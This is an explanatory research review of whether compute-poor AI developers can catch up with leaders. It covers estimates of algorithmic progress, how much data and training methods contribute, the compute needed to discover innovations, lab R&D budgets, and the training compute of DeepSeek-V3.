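*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper by several of the same authors, also concludes that scale-dependent progress would not change the long-run result. In its framework, such progress has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Convergence fails if the small developer's own progress stops, as in the extreme model where better algorithms are useless without more compute.

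### From loss to useful capability

To connect loss with capability, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. They found that scores followed an S-shaped curve as loss fell, rising slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off. On such a curve, the leader pulls ahead during the steep part and the meek developer catches up on the plateau. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

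The plateau on a test occurs partly because a score cannot exceed 100%, however much better one model becomes than another. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge this, and also that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in capability. For example, few of the tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens correctly. The researchers are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn more than how to imitate human text.

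Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between developers on it eventually disappears even as their difference in compute grows exponentially, and "mighty" if the gap does not disappear. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same models can look weak or strong depending on the scoring method. Suppose a task has many steps, each step has an independent chance of going wrong, and one error ruins the task. The small developer's model fails 1.24% of steps and the leader's fails 1%, which matches the ratio of their losses if errors are proportional to reducible loss. Better methods and more compute then cut both error rates tenfold.

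| | Small developer | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 100-step tasks, at first | 29% | 37% | 8 points |
| Success on 100-step tasks, later | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, at first | 56 steps | 69 steps | 13 steps |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, later | 559 steps | 693 steps | 134 steps |

The two models have become nearly equivalent for a customer who only needs 100-step tasks, but the leader's advantage in steps has grown tenfold for a customer who wants to hand over the longest possible task. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can notice and correct some of their errors. Still, software developers already have both kinds of need.

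In direct competition, a leader may keep its rewards even when its technical advantage is tiny. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a slightly faster trading program, which can capture most of the profit from a price difference. In other contests, a small lead brings only a small advantage. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who compete for users' votes in comparisons between pairs of models. In this model, the chance of winning rises gradually with the difference in quality, so two nearly equal models each win about half the time. Diminishing returns can then crowd the top of the rankings. Data from the comparison site LM Arena show such crowding, and also show developers improving most in the categories where they lag. The rankings do not establish whether compute-constrained developers are the ones catching up.

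Pilz and colleagues and *Meek Models* therefore disagree mostly about what lies beyond today's capabilities. If a lower loss always brings another capability worth having, leaders will keep reaching it first. If useful capabilities run out, or if a fixed level is good enough, small developers will eventually have what they need. The second view is convincing for bounded tasks such as classifying images, but less so for long, open-ended work, where a more capable model remains more valuable. Even on bounded measures, Fogelson and colleagues expect gaps to widen before they narrow, and a small developer could go out of business in the meantime.

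### When a better method narrows the gap

Under Epoch AI's condition, which applies whichever measure is used, an efficiency improvement narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor side more. In the two-developer example, the result depends heavily on who has the method. If only the small developer knew about Transformers, its 10²¹ FLOP would be equivalent to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of LSTM training, about 130 times what the leader has. If only the leader knew about them, the tenfold gap would grow to more than 30,000x in LSTM compute.

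A secret method can therefore give a developer a greater advantage than a large stock of chips, for as long as it stays secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods specific to individual developers create differences of up to 61x in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A small developer at the efficient end of that range could more than make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, while one at the inefficient end would have almost no chance of catching up. The same study attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, which suggests that few developers there have turned greater efficiency into a lasting lead.

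Copying reduces these differences, but Epoch AI doubts that it favors the small developer enough to close a tenfold gap. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with limited information about how it worked. But large laboratories can copy small ones just as easily, especially when the small ones publish their methods, and researchers change jobs in both directions. Even a perfect copy takes time, because the small developer must complete a new training run while the leader keeps improving.

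A method that all developers use can still narrow the gap if its gain shrinks with scale, as appears to happen with strict data filtering. To close a tenfold gap completely, the method would have to multiply the small developer's effective compute by a factor ten times larger than the leader's.

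## How fast does the compute needed to match an older model fall?

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed to match an older language model falls range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. A developer with a tenth of the original compute would have to wait about five years to match a given model at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. The slow estimates cover pretraining in small runs, while the fast ones compare finished models on benchmarks (standard tests) and include every kind of improvement, even training on a stronger model's outputs.

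### Three estimates from released models

The usual historical baseline is about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, derived it from hundreds of language models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training text becomes more useful every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(mt))^p + B / (D × e^(gt))^q

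N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The exponents p and q determine how much the loss falls as parameters and data increase, while m and g are the yearly rates of improvement. The fit, which covers only pretraining, implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, a rate of 2.83x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports a later calculation with updated data, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x.

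*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different method and estimates that the compute needed to match an older model falls about 6x a year. The researchers combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in each family share a recipe. They fixed k at the average, 0.168, calculated b for the other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

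The estimated rate depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4x and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range across the three families is 1x to 50x. Llama 3.1 gives a higher rate than Llama 2 because it has the smallest k. If extra compute adds less capability, better recipes must explain more of the observed improvement. Each family contributes only four models, so the central estimate depends on twelve models from one company.

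The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of a range of score levels, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line falls by 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusts more falls by 57x a year, rounded to 60x in the title. Overall, Scher expected a 20x fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

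Scher's method directly measures catch-up, the compute saved when a newer model matches an older one. Forecasters often want to know instead how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new model. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that these two numbers can differ. When the gain depends on scale, they can differ widely. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, a Transformer needs about 340 times less compute to match a 10²²-FLOP LSTM, but an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a 10²²-FLOP Transformer.

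### Correcting for scale

The historical rate of 3x a year combines gains from new methods with the growing benefit of older methods as training runs get larger. Forethought separated the two for 2017 to 2025, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. As training runs grew, efficiency rose 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months, close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose only 155x, doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155x came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

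The current version of the paper shows the same pattern over a longer period. It gives a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year, for a developer whose training runs grew with the field's. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is 20x, or only 1.3x a year. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is slower than hardware progress, since Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give about 32x in a decade.

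A developer can switch to Transformers only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a skeptical essay, guesses that all other improvements to model design and training algorithms have raised compute efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need almost nine years to match a given model. Its author has never trained a language model and calls this a quick guess, but the low figure is consistent with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for refinements to the Transformer.

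### Bias from developers' choices

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises another doubt about the historical rate. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some have better ones and take this into account when deciding how much data and compute to use.

Whitfill considers a simplified case in which only data limits performance. The fit first estimates q, the effect of more data, and then divides the improvement over time by q to get the yearly rate g. Suppose the developers with the best algorithms use less data because they can beat their rivals without more. Their models do well despite the small datasets, so data seems to matter less than it does. The estimate of q is then too low, which makes g too high. If the developers with the best algorithms instead use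 the most data, q is too high and g is too low. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 93%, while a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%.

The available evidence suggests that the historical estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a q of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that their fit overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass comparison, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their dataset.

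A full ninefold correction is hard to believe. It would divide the exponential rate by nine, so if it held for compute as well as data, it would reduce 2.83x a year to about 1.12x, or less than 4x in total from 2012 to 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x over that period in experiments at only about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and larger runs gained more. Some upward bias is plausible, but its size is unknown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute from models trained with the same recipe.

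### Better data

None of these corrections explains how finished models could improve by 16x a year or more. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the main cause is better training data, which researchers have overlooked. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Millidge attributes this mostly to Qwen3's larger dataset and its many synthetic (AI-written) texts about mathematics, code and the other subjects that benchmarks cover. He says he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training both old and new designs on both old and new data to see which matters more.

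Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained models with combinations of recipe and text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, rather than with loss, which depends on the text.

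At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by 12x, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by 3.7x. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text consisted of the pages a trained classifier had picked as most useful from a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han estimate the combined gain at 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. This is not much more than the gain from data alone and well below the 44x expected if the two gains multiplied, so the compute savings clearly overlap. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects on the benchmark score predicts the combined score fairly well.

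The result depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection including patents, court opinions and computer code, scored lower on OLMES than models trained on the older Reddit-linked pages. A programming test might well have reversed that order. The experiment is also too small to capture much of the benefit of scale-dependent methods, and it starts after the switch to Transformers. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for larger models, as the studies of data filtering suggest. They also argue that the main achievement of model research was making very large training runs possible, which does not show up as a saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

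However, the experiment leaves out the synthetic text and expert-written examples that Millidge considers so important. Data may therefore have contributed more than 12x to the newest models. This matters to compute-constrained developers because using better data does not require more chips. Anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han tested. Expert-written examples are expensive, but a Chinese company with money and few chips can still buy them. But producing synthetic text takes compute or access to someone else's model.

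### Why catch-up on benchmarks looks so fast

The table shows how long a developer with a tenth of the original compute would wait to match a given model if each rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025, easy benchmarks | 1.57x | 61 months |
| Forethought | Pretraining at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025, loss | 1.9x | 43 months |
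| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining at all scales, 2012–2023, loss | 2.83x | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, models up to 2025, 38 benchmarks | 6x | 15 months |
| Scher, median | Finished models, 2023–2025, ten benchmarks | 16x | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57x | 7 months |

The difference between Scher's two figures comes mostly from a shortage of suitable models. At a score of 45, compute appears to fall by 30,000x a year. The trend at that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. This gap does not reflect a tenfold improvement in training efficiency within a week. Leaving out this score reduces the weighted average from 57x to about 25x. Scher's method also favors models whose compute has been underestimated,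 because it looks for the lowest compute estimate at each score. An early version gave 200x because of a few wrong entries in the database.

The median is more robust. It stayed at 16x when Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model that a critic singled out, and fell only to 13x when he used just the most reliable compute estimates. At a score of 20, the level with the longest good record, eight models over 28 months give a rate of 8.6x a year. A few unusual models can therefore explain the 57x figure, but removing them does not bring the rate down to 3x.

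Post-training, everything developers do to a model after pretraining, accounts for some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as about 10x more training compute would have. Spread over the two years or so that Scher studied, this gain would be about 3.2x a year. Multiplied by Ho and colleagues' 2.83x, that gives about 9x a year. But developers can make this switch only once, and it moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher compared models at their highest reasoning effort and did not count the extra compute they needed to answer.

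Two of Alibaba's models show how several causes combine. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies that the compute needed fell by at least 40x a year. The newer model reasons at length, and Scher found that it cost more to run on the benchmarks. But the two were about equal before post-training, so reasoning cannot explain the whole gain. The newer model is also a mixture of experts, which could have reduced training compute severalfold, and better data probably accounts for much of the rest.

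Scher's figures also count gains from training on a stronger model's outputs as progress, but leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. This is reasonable for estimating how soon others can match a leader, since the leader's model already exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to have been trained this way. Its appendix reports similar rates with them included, but developers often don't disclose how they trained their models, so the comparison can't show how much such training contributes.

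Benchmark targeting is harder to separate from real improvement. The index Scher used includes tasks that require operating software tools, which hardly any developers trained models to do in 2023. A small new model can beat a large old one on such tasks because it was trained on them. That helps customers who want those tasks done, but it does not mean the small model has caught up on everything else. Millidge expects that Llama 2 still contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure internet forum posts from 2008. Epoch AI thinks targeting should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because some of what models learn transfers to new tasks.

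Comparisons over longer periods suggest that the fastest rates are recent or specific to certain tests. In early 2026, the program nanochat could train a model matching OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, roughly 1/600 of what GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x of this and faster software 2.5x. That leaves 40x from better algorithms and data, or about 1.7x a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result. Epoch AI finds a rate of 2x to 5x a year for a larger model, GPT-3, by comparing it with gpt-oss-20b. This 2025 model took about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a test of general knowledge.

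Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate of progress, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Anson Ho, who made the estimate, also led the studies that produced the 3x and 6x estimates. He doubts that progress was as fast as 10x a year throughout the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, because that would make the newer model's methods a million times more efficient. For a developer trying to match a recent model on common benchmarks, 10x a year is a sensible central estimate. It implies that a developer with a tenth of the compute could match the model after about a year. It is a poor guide to what the same developer could achieve by improving algorithms alone, without better data, stronger models to learn from, or a one-time change such as reasoning.

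Scher also made a forecast that can test these rates. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model trained with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, would score at least 65. A critic of the method predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, but expected the index to overstate how much models had caught up. The deadline has now passed. A fair check requires scores from the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

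## How much compute does it take to discover an efficiency innovation?

Researchers sometimes find a better training method using little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Several innovations from 2024 took more than 10²³ FLOP. These figures leave out most failed experiments. A developer that copies an innovation avoids part of this compute but still has to make the method work in its own models.

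### From the idea to a confirmed gain

Discovery compute is used to find an innovation and confirm that it works at scale, while execution compute is used only to train a model with it. Coming up with the idea takes almost no compute. Noticing that it works takes small training runs, many of which test ideas that don't work. Confirming it takes a run large enough to show that the gain persists at scale.

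A gain that depends on scale can make the small runs misleading. Suppose an innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of

f(C) = (C / 10²⁰)^0.28

where C is the compute of the old method, as before. The exponent matches the one that Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. But this invented method breaks even at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the Transformer's line crosses the LSTM's near 10¹³.

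| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Result for the new method | Compute the new method needs to match it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.6x worse | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.9x worse | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁰ | Equal | 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 3.6x better | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁵ | 25x better | 4 × 10²³ |

A laboratory that tests the method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP will discard it. If it also tests at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, it will find that the method does worse at all three scales, but by a factor that shrinks from 6.9x to 3.6x to 1.9x as compute grows. If the laboratory extends that trend, it will expect the method to break even at 10²⁰ FLOP and to save compute beyond that.

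The three comparisons take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the execution compute in the table's last row. But few laboratories would risk their main training run on a method that has lost every test. Confirming the gain at the 10²² level takes another 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eighty times as much as the small runs combined. A shortage of compute is therefore most limiting at the confirmation stage.

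A developer with plenty of compute also needs less judgment. If it first tests the method at the 10²² level, it will see the 3.6x saving immediately, and even a clumsy version that loses half the gain will look worthwhile. Forethought argues more generally that as compute grows, it takes less "research taste" to recognize scale-dependent methods.

A method whose advantage grows quickly with scale doesn't necessarily take much compute to discover. The Transformer is such a method, and it was already ahead at the scales its inventors tested. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected the Kaplan scaling rule, brings almost no benefit in small runs and took far more compute to discover. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research attributes the error in the Kaplan rule partly to the small size of the models behind it. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about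 10²³ FLOP, around 2,600 times as much as those in the Transformer paper.

### Scaling ladders

A scaling ladder is a series of tests on larger and larger models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the ladder used to develop Beam, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. Reflection AI tested proposed changes on models that use 300 million to 6 billion parameters per token, keeping the ratio of training tokens to these active parameters constant.

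The company first fitted a scaling law to its existing recipe. For each modified model, it then calculated the compute-equivalent gain over that recipe. It accepted a change if the gain held across sizes and the change did not harm stability or benchmark results. Occasionally, it combined many proposed changes in a run at the next size up, which showed whether they worked together.

Reflection AI found little useful information in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. Beam's final run used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter and took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the ladder kept that ratio, testing a model with 500 million active parameters took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The invented method above would save about 2x at that scale, so Reflection AI could find it without extrapolation. The same test would take more than 7,000 times as much compute as the largest run in Gundlach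 and colleagues' experiments, which is more than many university groups can run.

A ladder must also reproduce the final run's shortage of data. Beam's final run repeated some text several times, but a small model drawing on the full collection would repeat hardly any of it. Reflection AI therefore shrank the collection in proportion to each test, so that every model repeated its text about as often as the final one. Without this step, small tests would exaggerate the value of strict filtering.

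### Noise and tuning

Two runs of the same method end at slightly different losses because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Reflection AI treats a change in efficiency as real only if it exceeds 5%. Extrapolation magnifies such errors. Suppose a laboratory tests a method at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each measured gain has an independent error of about 5%. Its forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP will typically be off by about 28%. If the errors are 50%, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of 7.5, so a true 25x gain might appear as 3x or 190x.

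Poor tuning can cause large errors in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) looked for scaling laws in Transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With four combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law emerged at 64 combinations and became accurate only at 256.

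Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

This pattern can also make a method with no real advantage look promising. If researchers tune a new method less carefully than the old one, it will do badly in small models and recover in larger ones, just as the invented method above would. Poor tuning might therefore explain why sparse attention improved so sharply between the two model sizes that Sanderson and colleagues tested.

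Tuning very small models thoroughly takes relatively little compute. When parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size. According to Lourie and colleagues, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. They used about 1,500 small runs to revisit whether a Transformer's normalization layers should come before or after the main calculation in each sublayer. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The small runs supported the same answer and together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

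However, the extrapolation was inconclusive. "After" appeared to perform better at larger scales if each design had its own irreducible loss, but "before" remained better if both designs shared one. Small runs could not show which assumption was right, because estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely between samples of runs. Lourie and colleagues therefore gave more weight to results close to the sizes they had tested. That is sensible in general, but it would lead a laboratory to reject a method that becomes better only beyond those sizes.

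Many small runs are also a poor substitute for large ones when the innovation is better data. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because pretraining loss isn't a reliable guide to capability when the training text changes. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small experiments predict the best training data, uses benchmark performance instead. To save compute, it sets learning rates by rules of thumb and completes repeated runs only at its largest model size, one billion parameters.

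Small tests can mislead in later stages of training too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that rankings of methods at 3 billion parameters or fewer did not predict rankings at 7 billion. The choice of loss function changed scores by only about one percentage point. One common method's score varied by about two points when only the random starting point changed, although this estimate comes from just two runs.

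### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, recorded the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
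| ZeRO (divides the memory needed for training among chips) | 2019 | Negligible |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to discover. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. But they often needed many chips. ZeRO used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, and another method for dividing work among chips used the equivalent of about 480.

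For the other innovations, compute per paper grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying cheaper chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

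This result describes the earlier years better than the recent ones. Of the catalogue's eight innovations from 2024, none fits within GPT-2's training compute, and seven took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. The estimate for eight H100s doesn't cover 2024, because the catalogue has no hardware figures for that year's innovations.

If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to discover. The FLOP figure excludes innovations that need hardly any operations. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, which a well-funded startup could afford but most university groups could not.

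The catalogue probably understates the compute needed for discovery. It omits failed experiments and early explorations that the papers don't report. If one idea in ten works and each gets the same amount of testing, finding a successful idea takes ten times the compute used to test that idea alone. The catalogue also omits later work that confirmed an innovation at scale, unless the original paper included it. Some of the growth in compute could therefore come from papers reporting more of this confirmation work.

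Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it changed the whole field or saved a little memory. His list also cannot include methods that researchers discarded after disappointing small-scale tests, so it is weak evidence about how many such methods a lab with few chips would miss.

The compute required could also be lower than these figures, which measure what researchers used and may exceed what they needed. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation.

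### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts include the cost of failed experiments, which papers leave out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The Chinese companies' research spending comes from stock-market filings. The table applies the paper's percentages to the totals.

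| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models, so it is an upper limit on discovery spending. It is also measured in dollars, and a dollar usually buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run because chips sit idle between tests and some jobs fail.

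The budgets show why the cost of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. The widely quoted cost of DeepSeek-V3, for example, covers only its final run. OpenAI also outspent MiniMax and Zhipu AI by a larger factor on exploration than on final runs. It spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and about 41 times as much on everything else. For Zhipu AI, the ratios were 18 and 24.

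If followers could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they would spend relatively little on experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expect a follower to devote a larger share of its research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video models. Excluding their training compute lowers its share to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the calculation still includes the research spending on those models. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

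The leaders' budgets have since grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of MiniMax's yearly research compute budget in less than a day and a half, though Anthropic's total also includes the cost of serving customers.

### What followers can skip

Followers learn from publications, rumors and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes they learn only that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other laboratories may put effort into a problem once they know somebody has solved it. This knowledge would be especially valuable for the invented method above, since a follower that knows the method works at 10²⁵ FLOP has no reason to abandon it after a bad result at 10¹⁸. But a bad result might also come from a mistake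 in the follower's own version, and small tests would not easily distinguish such a mistake from the effect of small scale.

A group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 knowing its general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. According to Epoch AI, their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train. The compute comparison covers only the training of the finished systems, so it can't be used to estimate how much discovery compute the academics saved. Their lower score suggests that they lacked some of what DeepMind had learned.

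Reasoning models also spread quickly, and several laboratories released their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the delay between discovery and reproduction was probably longer. Anthropic also had far more compute than a typical follower.

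In both cases, followers avoided much of the search for a promising direction. They still had to find out which details worked and then complete their own training run, which might take three months.

Secrecy at the leading laboratories should increase the compute needed to copy their innovations, but there is little evidence of how much. OpenAI kept most of o1's training method secret, which delayed its rivals by only months. Large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some knowledge stays private, although better data or engineering could also explain them.

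Developers of open-weight models still share a lot about their methods. Reflection AI used a method from DeepSeek for spreading work evenly among experts, and its report lists alternatives that worked less well. Followers can use such reports to avoid failures as well as to copy successes. This source of information is uncertain, though, because companies change their policies. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but, according to Epoch AI, has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

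## What did DeepSeek-V3 save, and how?

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model, released five months earlier, but V3 scored higher on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek ran. It became the standard example of a developer with restricted chips catching up through better methods. The saving was probably real, but V3 looks less exceptional beside other models of the time, and DeepSeek had far more compute than a small laboratory.

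### Operations and chip-hours

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count toward training compute, so the usual rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11.5 times DeepSeek-V3's. The Llama chip-hours in the table are Meta's figures, as reported in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, and the number of chips comes from Meta.

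| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 11 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11 |
| Chips | 2,048 | Over 16,000 | 8 |

The rule leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with text length. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) include it in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* and count 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, which brings the overall ratio closer to 10.

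DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The company measured about 385 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. At that speed, the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining amount to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying 14.8 trillion tokens by 250 billion operations per token gives the same total. Outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of tokens, so the agreement doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported everything.

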